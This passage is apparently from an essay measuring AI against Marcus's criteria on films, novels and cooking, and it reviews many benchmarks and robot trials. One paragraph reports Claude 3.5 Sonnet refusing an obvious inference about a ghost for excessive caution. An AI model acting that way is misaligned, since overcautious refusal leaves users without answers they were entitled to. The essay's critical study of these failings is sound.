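Newer models do this too. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 by giving them only the films' titles and release years. Each model answered about 40 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers then removed 151 of their 779 questions to bring the models down to the level of guessing.

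Testing a model on a recent film makes it less likely to answer from what it already knows, but doesn't rule that out. Ghermi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could answer over 80 per cent of questions about popular films from before 2021 when given only the title, and did much worse on films released after their training data ended. Some new films, including *Dune: Part Two* and *Wicked*, were exceptions because their stories were already familiar from famous novels or older films.

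Zaranis and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by choosing old films with few online reviews. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 45.4 per cent of the pairs right when given only the title, the year and the statements, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. It may have drawn on plots in its training data. It may also have picked out true statements because they sounded more natural than the false ones, which is a risk whenever people invent wrong answers. Paritosh and Marcus's guesser would have helped to expose either problem.

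Models may also score well by reading the subtitles rather than watching the film. In the same test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.9 per cent from subtitles alone and 37.9 per cent from pictures alone. Adding the pictures to the subtitles raised its score by only five points, so it relied mostly on reading. Pictures helped GPT-5 more on the amateur films, where it scored 37.7 per cent with subtitles, 28.6 per cent with pictures and 56.2 per cent with both, a gain of more than 18 points over subtitles alone. The difference might come from the films, the questions or the models.

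It is fair for AI to use the dialogue, since human viewers rely on it too. But a system that learns almost nothing from the picture has shown that it can follow a script, which is closer to Marcus's criterion about novels than to his criterion about films. Neither study tested people on the subtitles alone, so it is hard to say how well a good reader would do with them.

Guessing also raises scores on questions with a short list of possible answers. In the test by Zaranis and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 79.8 per cent of individual statements correctly, and people judged 90.5 per cent correctly. A guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time, so if both guessed whenever they didn't know, Gemini knew the answer about 60 per cent of the time and people about 81 per cent.

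*Video-MME-v2* reduces the reward for lucky guesses by scoring related questions in groups. In some groups, a model that gets two of the four questions right receives only a quarter of the marks. In the others, only correct answers before the first mistake count. This scoring lowers Gemini 3 Pro's result from 66.1 to 49.4, but people's only from 94.9 to 90.7. People who understood a video usually got the whole group right, while the model's correct answers were more scattered.

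### Has AI met the criterion?

AI can do this on the lenient reading, where occasional success is enough. GPT-5 correctly answered more than half of the open-ended questions about short films it had probably never read about, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about four out of five statements on full-length films.

The ordinary reading of this criterion is that AI must describe what is going on in a film as well as a competent person would, and nobody has shown that it can. The models of 2025 were clearly worse than people at following stories. Models from late 2026 may have caught up on straightforward films, but that is a guess based on the pace of improvement.

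AI cannot do this if Marcus's criterion is read strictly. He asked for an accurate account, so a judge could reject a system for a single mistake. The people in these studies would also have failed by that standard, because they got about one statement in ten wrong after watching the film.

On the available evidence, AI is further from completing the film task in the Brundage bet than from meeting the 2022 criterion. The task includes everything in that criterion and also requires the system to know when to laugh and to summarize the film without spoilers, neither of which these studies test. Avoiding spoilers adds difficulty because the system has to work out which events a new viewer would want to discover for themselves.

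A test that could settle whether AI meets the criterion on its ordinary reading would use many full-length films released after the model's training data ended, preferably with original stories. *ECP-Bench* (2026) shows that collecting recent material is practical. Its questions about individual titles cover only those released since 1 January 2026, but they ask about things such as the studio and opening revenue, not the plot. In the test still needed, the model would get both pictures and sound and answer in its own words, and testers would compare its score with those of people who had seen the film once. Other people would answer from only the subtitles, or only the title and trailer, to show how much watching the film improved the answers. For the Brundage bet, judges would also check a summary for spoilers and invented details, and compare where the model predicted laughter with where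 a cinema audience laughed.

Copyright is probably the biggest practical obstacle to such a test. Zaranis and colleagues used public-domain films, and Ghermi and colleagues used amateur ones, partly because researchers can't freely share commercial films. To run a test on new releases, researchers would need either to get the studios' permission or to publish the questions and scores without the films.

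## Can AI read a novel and reliably answer questions about it?

A language model can take in every word of a novel, but it sees only some of the frames of a film. This makes Marcus's second criterion a cleaner test of understanding, because a wrong answer about the novel can't be the result of missing frames. Marcus thinks the key to meeting the criterion would be going beyond the literal text.

### What readers bring to a book

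In *Rebooting AI* (2019), Marcus and Davis explained the problem with a scene from *Farmer Boy*, a children's novel by Laura Ingalls Wilder. Almanzo, a boy who has found a wallet full of money, asks Mr Thompson whether he has lost one. Thompson jumps, slaps his hand to his pocket and shouts that he has, and that it had fifteen hundred dollars in it.

Wilder never says whether Thompson knew his wallet was missing before the boy spoke, but any reader can tell that he didn't, since a man who already knew would have no reason to jump or feel for it. To work this out, a reader has to know that people keep wallets in their pockets, can lose one without noticing, and check when someone suggests they have. Wilder left this out because she could count on her readers to know it.

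Marcus and Davis complained that the reading programs of the time could find answers stated in a passage but could not infer what the author had left unsaid. Chatbots have since become good at inferring such things in short scenes. Novels are harder because the clues may be hundreds of pages apart.

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Kristen Perrin's mystery *How to Solve Your Own Murder*. The chapters set in 1966 reveal that Emily was pregnant and that the father was either John or Lord Gravesdown. Her baby, Laura, later had a daughter, Annie. Late in the book, John tells Annie that he is her grandfather, so he must be Laura's father. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected that conclusion because the text never explicitly identified the father.

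### How a model takes in a whole book

Current models can fit a 100,000-word novel in their context windows. Such a novel takes up roughly 130,000 tokens, judging by the novels that Karpinska and colleagues used, which averaged 98,500 words, or about 127,000 tokens. In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a context window of 232,000 tokens and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with a window of a million tokens, or about 775,000 words, which is longer than almost any novel.

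A model may still make poor use of a book that fits in its context window. For each word of its answer, it weights every token in the window, and tokens with more weight have more influence on what it writes next. In a novel, a few important sentences share that weight with more than a hundred thousand tokens of other text.

Karpinska and colleagues measured this effect by asking models about one short story, giving them either that story alone or the entire collection it came from. Claude 3 Opus did up to 44.5 percentage points worse when the irrelevant stories were included, while the Gemini models held up fairly well. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Fiction.liveBench tests for the same weakness by asking each question about several versions of a story, from a heavily shortened one to the original.

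Software can search a novel for relevant passages and give a model only those instead of the whole book. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) cut novels into pieces of roughly 400 words and gave models the three that most resembled the question. When the whole book fitted in a model's context window, giving the model all of it raised accuracy by an average of 10.9 points compared with this simple search. The advantage fell to 4.4 points when the model could search up to eight times, using what it had found to decide what to look for next.

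Zhang and colleagues took the search method further by training a small model to keep notes as it went through a book. The model never held more than 20,000 tokens at once, but it correctly answered 67.8 per cent of the questions in four tests, at about one cent per question. GLM-5.3, with whole books in its context window, got 74.3 per cent right at about 27 cents per question. Reading everything was still more accurate, but a model that searches selectively can apparently skip most of a novel and answer many questions about it.

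### True and false claims about new novels

NoCha, a test built by Karpinska and colleagues, is the closest to what Marcus had in mind. It has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, 63 of which came out in 2023 or 2024. People who had read the books wrote the pairs, each with one true claim and one false claim about the same event or character. A model receives the whole book and judges one claim at a time. As in the film test by Zaranis and colleagues, it gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing scores about 25 per cent.

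NoCha's website gives a pair of claims about *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy mystery by Robert Jackson Bennett. In the true claim, a character tries and fails to work out what kind of portal a key opens, while in the false one she succeeds. She can't succeed in the novel because the "key" is the cure for a poison. One model denied that the key came from a wooden chest when it judged the true claim, but didn't object to the same detail when it judged the false one. If the claims had been scored separately, the model would have earned a point without understanding the story.

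OpenAI's GPT-4o did best in 2024, getting 55.8 per cent of pairs right. The researchers asked people who had read six of the books to check 152 claims, and they agreed with the answer key on 97.4 per cent of them. That figure is for single claims, so comparing it with 55.8 per cent exaggerates the gap. GPT-4o judged about 77 per cent of single claims correctly, about 20 points below the readers.

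The models did worst when the evidence was spread across the book. For 121 of the pairs, annotators recorded how much of the book a person would need to judge them, and nearly half required the whole story. The table gives the combined accuracy of six commercial models on these pairs, and the accuracy of GPT-4o with only 50 excerpts found by keyword search.

| Evidence needed | Six models, whole book | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
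|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 59.8% | 73.3% |
| One longer passage | 47.6% | 45.8% |
| The whole book | 41.6% | 41.4% |

The search helped GPT-4o most when the answer was in one place. This makes sense, because a search finds passages that share words with the claim, and a clue to someone's motive may share none. An older kind of test made models look much better than they were because its answers were also in one place. Researchers hide an unrelated sentence in a long document and ask the model to find it. A version of GPT-4 Turbo did this perfectly in documents about as long as a novel, but GPT-4 Turbo got only 40.2 per cent of NoCha's pairs right.

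The six models did worse on novels set in invented worlds. They scored 56.4 per cent on historical fiction but 38.8 per cent on fantasy and other speculative fiction, where a reader has to learn the rules of the world from the book. The speculative novels were also longer on average, which may account for some of the difference.

The models and books in these experiments are now more than two years old. Using a novel from 2023 was a good way to avoid contamination in 2024, but a model built in 2026 may have trained on reviews of it or even on the text. Changing the characters' names doesn't solve this. *∞Bench* (2024) changed them in well-known novels, but Karpinska and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo could still recognise the originals from excerpts and point out what had changed.

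### Scores from newer models

Du and colleagues used a language model and encyclopedia articles to write 11,584 questions about 103 English and Chinese novels. To deal with contamination, they dropped any that at least one of four leading models could answer without the book. After this and other checks, 1,124 questions remained. Without the novels, no model got more than 11.7 per cent of them right. With the novels, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, got 79.6 per cent and GPT-4.1 got 72.1 per cent.

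Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well on the longest novels as on the shorter ones, while the other models did worse on the longest ones. Its true performance was probably a little better than its score. The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found only 95 fully correct, so even a perfect reader might lose about five points.

Zhang and colleagues give the most recent scores. They put whole books into the models' context windows and used another language model to mark the short written answers:

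| Test | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| NovelQA | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| LiteraryQA | 51.0% | 76.6% |
| NovelHopQA | 54.0% | 75.8% |
| SagaScale (37 English questions) | 51.4% | 75.7% |

To save money, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 at most 100 questions from each test, so chance alone could move most of its scores by nine or ten points. Its LiteraryQA score is too low for chance to explain. Its smaller context window may have lowered its scores on long books, and it may have had trouble with the instructions. When they had GPT-5.5 search the books instead, only 21.4 per cent of its attempts ended with an answer in the required format. GLM-5.3's scores are therefore the better guide to what models could do in 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

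A score of about 75 per cent also means different things on different tests. For *NovelQA*, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024) had people write questions about novels that average more than 200,000 tokens. According to *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the test has 2,305 questions on 89 novels, covering relationships, character, plot, settings and how many times something happens. Karpinska and colleagues criticise one question that asks how often a character named Bran has "jumped off and ran", which even someone who loved the book might not know. A model can lose points on such questions while following the plot well, or gain them by counting carefully without understanding the events.

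Models do worse when asked about the state of the whole story. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) asked seven leading models to report a novel's plot, the layout of its world and how much time had passed. None had a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, which is about half an average novel. Gemini 2.5 Pro's steady results on long books came from a different kind of task. The answer to a question about one event is somewhere in the text, but a model can work out how much time has passed only by keeping track from beginning to end.

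### Omissions and inventions in summaries

Summaries can show weaknesses that questions miss, because a question directs a model to something in the book, while a summary requires it to select what matters. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) had five models summarise each of 26 new books. They split the summaries into 3,158 claims and hired 14 people who had recently read one or more of the books to check each claim against the novel.

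The readers accepted about 91 per cent of the claims in summaries by Claude 3 Opus, the best of the five models, and 69 per cent of those by Mixtral, the worst. The summaries averaged more than 20 claims each, so even a low error rate meant that most contained a mistake. Readers faulted at least one claim in all but five of the 130 summaries.

Many of the errors were plausible inventions. One summary had the mother of a dead novelist confront the woman who had sold her daughter's manuscript, a scene that would suit the story but isn't in it. Models also confused characters with people named in the author's biography or the dedications at the back of the book. Readers complained of missing information in about half of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and in more than 80 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's.

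Claude 3 Opus also gave too much space to the ending in at least a fifth of its summaries. In *Attention Flows* (2026), Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues compared the Wikipedia summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They matched each sentence to the chapters it described and found that these newer models also gave more space to the ends of the books than Wikipedia's writers did.

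This is weaker evidence of misunderstanding than an invented scene would be. Sensible readers can disagree with Wikipedia's editors about what matters in a novel, and Hicke and colleagues used another language model to do the matching, which it did well but imperfectly. Still, a model that neglects the first half of a novel may struggle to explain why a character changed. Nobody has repeated Kim and colleagues' claim-by-claim check at a similar scale on the models of late 2026, so it isn't clear how much those models still make up.

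### Lies, hints and open questions

An AI model can judge a claim about a novel correctly but make mistakes in its explanation, which a check of the verdict alone would miss. GPT-4o reached the correct verdict on a claim about Laura McHugh's *Safe and Sound*, but it cited a lie told by a character named Tyson as evidence. It also quoted a passage in which Tyson grabs someone by the neck, which appears nowhere in the novel. Karpinska and colleagues checked the explanations that models gave for correct verdicts and found mistakes in 16.9 per cent of Claude 3 Opus's and 21.7 per cent of GPT-4o's.

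A narrator who lies or is mistaken is harder to handle because there may be no other voice to correct the account. The reader has to notice inconsistencies in the story. None of the tests above scores this separately, so there is little evidence on how well current models do it.

Some failures come from too much caution. In Nora Roberts's *Inheritance*, the ghost of Sonya's grandmother plays music to cheer her up and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to call this ghost benevolent because the text did not explicitly say so. It identified her as helpful but did not draw the obvious conclusion, which is almost exactly the failing Marcus described in his phrase about the literal text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models may not make this mistake.

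In other cases, readers disagree. People have argued for about a century over whether the ghosts in Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* are real or the governess imagines them. A good answer would explain what supports each view, but a test with one correct answer per question can't give credit for that. Test makers usually leave such questions out. Karpinska and colleagues reviewed every pair for claims that seemed subjective, which helps explain why their readers agreed so often. The tests therefore measure understanding of the parts of a novel that have definite answers, and show much less about interpretation.

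### How close is AI to meeting the criterion?

On the lenient reading, AI has met this criterion. In 2024, GPT-4o correctly judged most pairs of claims about new novels, and GLM-5.3 now gets about three-quarters of open-ended questions right.

On the ordinary reading, AI may have met this criterion, but nobody has shown that it has. A competent reader makes few mistakes about the main events and motives of a novel they have just finished. If a model is right 75 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will answer ten questions in a row correctly only about 6 per cent of the time. At the 97.4 per cent accuracy of NoCha's human readers, that rises to about 77 per cent. The comparison makes the models look worse than they are, since some of their errors come from faulty answer keys or from details that people forget too. But NoCha is the only one of these tests with a clear human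 score for comparison, and its published results are from 2024.

Informed opinion is more favourable than the test scores. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review on the forum LessWrong, says AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task in the Brundage bet, though this is one person's judgement, given without test results. A Metaculus forecast with 402 participants gave a 99 per cent chance that AI would meet Marcus's criterion before 2030.

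On the strict reading, AI has not met the criterion, because every model tested makes mistakes about plots and characters. Human readers would fail too, because they disagreed with NoCha's answer key on four of 152 claims.

The Brundage bet has a similar task, but the novels must be new and mainstream, and the system may not read reviews of them. It also limits questions beyond the literal text to inferences that would be clear to ordinary people. This should make the task easier to judge, since it excludes questions like whether James's ghosts are real. A judge could buy several novels in the week they came out and ask people who had just finished them to write the questions.

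## Can a robot cook in a kitchen it has never seen?

Cooking is the only one of Marcus's five criteria that requires a body. It also requires acting in time, because butter can burn while a robot works out what to do next, whereas a film or novel doesn't change while an AI works on it. Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks out of their later bet so that it would not depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, but in the 2022 offer cooking counts as much as any other criterion.

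### From a cup of coffee to a cook's job

Wozniak's test requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. The machine has to find the kitchen, the coffee, a mug and water, and work out how the household makes its coffee, which might be with a filter machine, a capsule machine, or a kettle and a jar of instant. Most adults could do this after searching a few cupboards.

Engineers have long been able to build a machine that fills a cup when the cup is always in the same place. Making coffee in an unfamiliar house is harder because nobody has arranged the house for the robot.

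Marcus's own criterion is much harder to meet. Coffee takes one recipe, and an appliance usually controls the heat and timing. A competent cook makes many dishes, uses knives and hot pans, and watches several things at once. A cook also has to judge the food along the way, such as when a frying onion is done, while a coffee machine stops by itself. Mistakes are more dangerous too, since undercooked chicken can make people ill and a gas ring left on can start a house fire.

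### What counts as cooking on Metaculus

Marcus didn't say how many kitchens or dishes he had in mind. Barnett filled in the numbers for his Metaculus question. To get a yes before 2030, someone must give a public and credible demonstration of a robot that can:

- cook in at least three kitchens that it did not see in training;
- make at least twenty non-trivial dishes from an ordinary cookbook, each with three or more ingredients and more preparation than putting them on a plate and microwaving them;
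- fail with no more than 1 per cent of dishes, where a failure is anything that stops it from making the intended "edible and familiar dish";
- learn where things are in the kitchen, and how to use them, in no more than a week;
- finish within 130 per cent of the average time a professional cook would take.

These conditions are lenient about unfamiliar kitchens. Three kitchens is a small sample, and a week is far longer than a human cook would need to find the equipment. The time limit is strict, because the robot has only 26 minutes to make a dish that takes a professional 20, which would be fast for any household robot working today. The limit on failures applies to dishes, not individual movements, so the robot may drop a spoon if the dish still turns out acceptably.

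### One omelette, thirty steps

A mushroom omelette is about as simple as a dish can be and still satisfy Barnett's rule about ingredients. It still requires most of what a robot cook would have to be able to do:

| Step | In the omelette | What differs from kitchen to kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Eggs, mushrooms, butter, bowl, knife, pan | The contents of every cupboard and drawer |
| Open | The fridge, the egg box, a drawer | Handles, catches and child locks |
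| Grasp | An egg, without dropping or crushing it | The size and weight of pans and tools |
| Cut | The mushrooms | The sharpness of the knife, the height of the worktop |
| Heat | Melt the butter without burning it | Gas, ceramic or induction, and which knob works which ring |
| Judge doneness | Stop when the eggs have just set | How quickly the pan heats up |
| Recover from a slip | Fish a piece of shell out of the bowl | Whatever has gone wrong this time |

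The cook repeats some of these steps, such as cracking an egg or slicing a mushroom, so thirty is a modest count for the whole dish. Suppose a robot gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the dish. The robot will then get all thirty right with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent, and spoil about one omelette in four. To stay within Barnett's 1 per cent limit, it would have to get each step right about 99.97 per cent of the time, or make roughly one mistake in 3,000 steps.

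Most mistakes in real kitchens don't ruin the dish, because cooks notice and fix them. If the robot repaired nine out of ten of its slips, only one step in a thousand would go wrong for good, and 97 per cent of the omelettes would succeed. Learning to recover from slips could therefore help a robot more than becoming slightly more precise. But it has to notice a slip before it can repair it, and there are many different kinds to recognise.

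### How robots learn from people

Most of the household robots that have made the news since 2025 learn largely by imitation. The roboticist Benjie Holson describes the usual method in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. An operator controls the robot remotely, either by moving a second copy, whose movements the robot mirrors, or by wearing a virtual-reality headset and using hand controllers. The operator performs a 10-to-30-second task hundreds of times while a computer records everything. Engineers then train a neural network to mimic the recordings.

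The network is usually a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained one. The company started with a network already trained on pictures and text from the web, which gave it some knowledge of what a plate is and where dirty ones go. It then adjusted the network to make it as likely as possible to do what the operator had done in the recordings. Formally, this means maximising the average of log π(a | o, ℓ) over the recordings, where a is the next short run of movements, o is the camera images and joint-sensor readings, ℓ is the instruction, and π is the probability that the network assigns to those movements. A language model learns to predict the next word in much the same way.

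The π0.5 model works in two stages. If it is told to put the dishes in the sink, it first generates a smaller instruction, such as "pick up the cup", and then the movements to carry it out. It sends the robot new target positions for its arms and grippers, and a new target velocity for its wheeled base, fifty times a second. Only about 400 hours of its training data came from mobile robots doing chores in real homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robot, laboratory tasks and captioned pictures.

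A network trained this way is most dependable when the scene resembles its recordings. A new lamp changes the colours and shadows in every image. A new drawer handle may need a grip that no operator ever used. Small errors can also build up, because a robot that reaches slightly too far may end up in a position for which it has no recorded example to follow. Black and colleagues report that their model's persistent problems included unfamiliar drawer handles, cupboards that were physically hard to open, and spills that the robot's arm hid from its cameras.

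Robots also have little or no sense of touch, which Holson thought would hold them back. He was surprised to learn that Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he explains that a wrist camera shows the rubber fingers squashing when they grip something, or the knife pressing into the bread, and the network infers the force from that. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the robotics company Figure, describes a robot with touch sensors in its hands and cameras in its palms. Neither approach would let a robot detect whether a chicken thigh is cooked at the bone, but it could use a thermometer, as many people do.

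### Eleven medals, but no fried egg

Holson posted his "Humanoid Olympic Games" in September 2025 because he thought robot sports missed the point and people wanted robots to do their chores. He set fifteen challenges, with bronze, silver and gold levels in each of five events: doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet jobs. A robot had to work autonomously in an uncut video at normal speed, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson took. He expected it to be a year or a year and a half before robots could do the hardest challenges.

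Physical Intelligence published its attempts three months later. Scientific American credits the company with 11 of the 15. The company's account, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), describes 10, plus an orange that a robot peeled with a metal tool. The company did not count the orange because Holson's rules forbade tools, but Scientific American may have. In April 2026, GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reported that a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era had peeled an orange with its hands.

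Frying an egg was not among Holson's first eleven challenges, although Scientific American illustrates its interview with a picture of him cracking an egg into a pan. He included it in a second, harder set, which he published after robots had completed most of the first. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, he asks the robot to fry the egg sunny side up with a runny yolk and plate it. He says that he can slide an egg out of the pan without breaking it only two times in three, so a robot as good as Holson would fail Barnett's test by a wide margin.

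None of the first fifteen challenges involves cooking with heat. The closest is making a peanut butter sandwich, which requires the robot to scoop, spread and cut, then close the jar. Another challenge is washing a greasy pan, which is part of a cook's job, but Marcus was asking about cooking.

Physical Intelligence's robots worked autonomously, but by the company's own figures their average success rate was 52 per cent, and on average they got 72 per cent of the way through a task. Holson awards his medals based on a video, which can show that a robot did something once but not how many attempts it took. Physical Intelligence also trained its model separately for each challenge, mostly with less than nine hours of new data. This is good evidence that robots can now learn a new chore quickly, but it doesn't show that they could do the same chore in someone else's house.

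### Tidying up in strangers' homes

Black and colleagues tested robots running π0.5 in three real homes that were absent from its training data. The tasks were tidying rather than cooking, and included putting dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. The robots worked autonomously for two to five minutes at a time. The researchers, who work for the company that makes the model, reported that the robots succeeded consistently, but their scoring gave credit for partial success, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about half the marks.

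More importantly, they tested how performance depends on the number of homes a robot learns from. They trained versions of the model on chores recorded in 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, then tested them in mock homes that were new to all of them. Performance generally improved with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves. For simple tidying, then, training in about a hundred homes may be enough for a robot to do as well in a new home as in one it has trained in. Cooking would probably take more, since the robot would have to use the kitchen as well as tidy it.

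Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a later model that came closer to cooking. The company asked it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, which it had never been shown how to do. The robot made a reasonable attempt after a few false starts but did not finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the job step by step. After several rounds of coaching, the company trained the model on the spoken instructions, and the robot could then do the job on its own. Engineers searched the training data for anything similar and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some footage from a public collection.

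A robot that can learn to use an appliance from spoken advice would benefit from the week that Barnett allows. But loading an air fryer is a small part of cooking, and the appliance does the rest. The same model can make espresso about as well as Physical Intelligence's specialised models. This is close to passing Wozniak's coffee test, but the model had learned from recordings of earlier robots practising the task, and in Wozniak's test both the house and the coffee maker would be new.

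Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, has run the largest test in unfamiliar homes so far. In September 2026 it rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots, running a new model called Helix 2.5, tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that the company collected no training data in those homes and that the toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot, though it had practised the three chores elsewhere. An attempt counted only if the robot finished the whole job. To tidy a living room, it had to pick up all 13 to 15 toys, with at most a minute for each. An attempt failed if a person stepped in for safety reasons.

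Under these rules the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 per cent, according to Levi in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*. A robot with that success rate can still be fairly skilled at individual steps. If it dealt correctly with all 14 toys in a room 56 per cent of the time, it would be handling each toy correctly about 96 per cent of the time but leaving nearly half of its rooms unfinished, the same problem as with the omelette.

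Figure designed this test much better than the usual robot video. It fixed the scoring rules in advance, and evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, also posted four hours of footage. But Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that nobody has independently reviewed the company's results.

Independent tests are rarer and smaller. Penn PAL Lab's *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* describes a university group's trial of an earlier Physical Intelligence model on a single robot arm. The group tried the arm on jobs such as folding a newspaper, in a workspace new to the model, and was largely impressed.

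Researchers at Stanford and Caltech have tried another approach, which Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes. Their system, HomeBody, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra to direct a small humanoid robot in a kitchen it had never seen. The robot first looks around the room and builds a three-dimensional model of it to keep track of where things are. Astra then chooses among five ready-made skills, such as grasping an object or opening a drawer. The robot gathered bags of coffee, threw away spoiled milk and found someone's pills in a drawer.

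The researchers have shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen. The robot stands still while Astra is processing, and pauses like that would burn food in a hot pan. Its finger motors also overheat, and some of the video runs at 14 times normal speed. Berliner Zeitung also cites a test by the non-profit organisation RoboCurve, in which Astra controlled two robot arms. It put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but succeeded at a harder task in only 2 of 20. The newest language models seem to have less trouble finding the right drawer than controlling a robot's hands.

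### The home robots of 2026

Nobody yet sells a robot that can cook dinner unaided in a customer's kitchen. The best-known household humanoid on offer is NEO, from the company 1X. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* gives the price as $20,000, or $499 a month, with the first American deliveries planned for 2026. NEO will arrive with what 1X calls basic autonomy, and owners can book a human expert to supervise it remotely for unfamiliar or complicated jobs. These sessions may provide useful training data, but if the expert controls the robot while it cooks, it has not met Marcus's criterion.

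Figure's most impressive kitchen demonstration came in January 2026, when a robot running its earlier model, Helix 02, unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes. *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) reports the company's claim that the robot performed 61 separate actions without human help. Helix 02 depended on data from the places where it would later work, so this was not a test in an unfamiliar kitchen. One successful run is also weak evidence of reliability. A robot that gets each action right 99 per cent of the time would complete all 61 on about 54 per cent of its attempts.

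Marcus mentioned Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, in his letter to Musk. Holson notes that its hands have 22 degrees of freedom, meaning 22 independent ways to move, which is plenty for holding a whisk. But he once worked on a robot hand with the same number and found it extremely hard to control. Tesla does not appear to have published a trial like Figure's in unfamiliar homes, so there is no failure rate to compare.

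In China, GigaAI has put 100 of its SeeLight S1 robots into household trials. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes one serving breakfast in a model apartment in Wuhan. It fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and had the meal on the table in under eight minutes. This was a single success in a model apartment, and Barnett's rules would not count a meal that only needs microwaving.

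Other companies are working on related tasks. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) reports that one maker claims its robot can chop vegetables, and Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, describes a San Francisco company that offers a cleaning service using humanoids. Progress in practical skills has been uneven. According to Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026), humanoids broke sprinting records at sporting events but struggled to hammer nails.

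### Machines that bring their own kitchen

Some robots already cook very well. One in Changsha makes chilli fried pork in just over two minutes, with AI controlling the heat, timing and seasoning (China Daily, *Cooking robots recreate dishes of master chefs as AI perfects recipes*, 2026). Chinese companies showed several advanced models at a robotics conference in Beijing in August (Wilkins, *Chinese Companies Are Unleashing AI-Powered Robo-Chefs*, 2026).

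A machine like this always uses its own pan and burner, so it never has to search a cupboard or work out an unfamiliar hob. Installing one in every house would not satisfy Marcus, who wanted a cook that could use the kitchen already there, and Barnett's conditions specify ordinary kitchens that people would find familiar. But these machines do show that AI can handle heat and timing when everything else stays fixed, so the remaining difficulty is mostly the requirement that the kitchen be "arbitrary".

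The two kinds of machine could also be combined. A household robot that can chop vegetables, put them in a tray and set the oven doesn't need to watch a pan. Barnett's conditions rule out dishes that only need microwaving, but not roasts and bakes, so the first robot to meet them may do so with twenty oven dishes.

### How soon could it happen?

Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away. In the Scientific American interview, after the results of his games, he says at least six. He shortened his estimate because robots began doing useful things in human spaces, even if only in demonstrations, much sooner than he had expected. He didn't shorten it further because getting from a good video to a product takes a long time. The self-driving car company Waymo, for example, was driving on public roads in 2009, but Holson couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

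He names reliability and safety as the main obstacles. Physical Intelligence's robots might fail if the table, lighting or sock changes, and each step towards handling such variety seems to take about ten times as much data. He worries especially about the safety of humanoids, because a robot on legs has to move quickly and forcefully to keep its balance, and falls over if it loses power. He would prefer arms on a wheeled base, which seems sensible in a kitchen with hot oil.

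Six years from the interview is 2032 at the earliest, after Marcus's 2029 deadline. But Holson was estimating when people would have useful robots at home, and Marcus's wording arguably requires only a demonstration. If so, the gap between a video and a product matters less, and success by 2029 looks more plausible than Holson's date suggests.

There are good reasons to expect faster progress. Holson knows the field well, yet by his own account he was off by about a year and three months on challenges he had expected to last at most a year and a half. Training data is also growing quickly. Figure focuses less on operators steering robots and more on people filming themselves doing ordinary chores. Levi reports that its video collection, Index, grows by about 35 minutes every second, or about 50,000 hours a day, compared with the 400 hours of household robot data used to train π0.5. An hour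 of video of a person doing chores probably teaches a robot less than an hour of its own movements, but it does help. Without Index, Helix 2.5's success rate in the 30 homes was only about 8 or 9 per cent.

The variety in this video may matter as much as the quantity. Figure's *Introducing Index* counts 116 different environments in every 1,000 hours, slightly more than the 104 locations that were enough for π0.5 to tidy a new home. This bears on Marcus's argument about rare cases, because companies are now trying to film so many homes that few differences between them will be new to a robot. That may work for differences such as drawer handles, but kitchen accidents such as fires will be harder to cover because people seldom film them.

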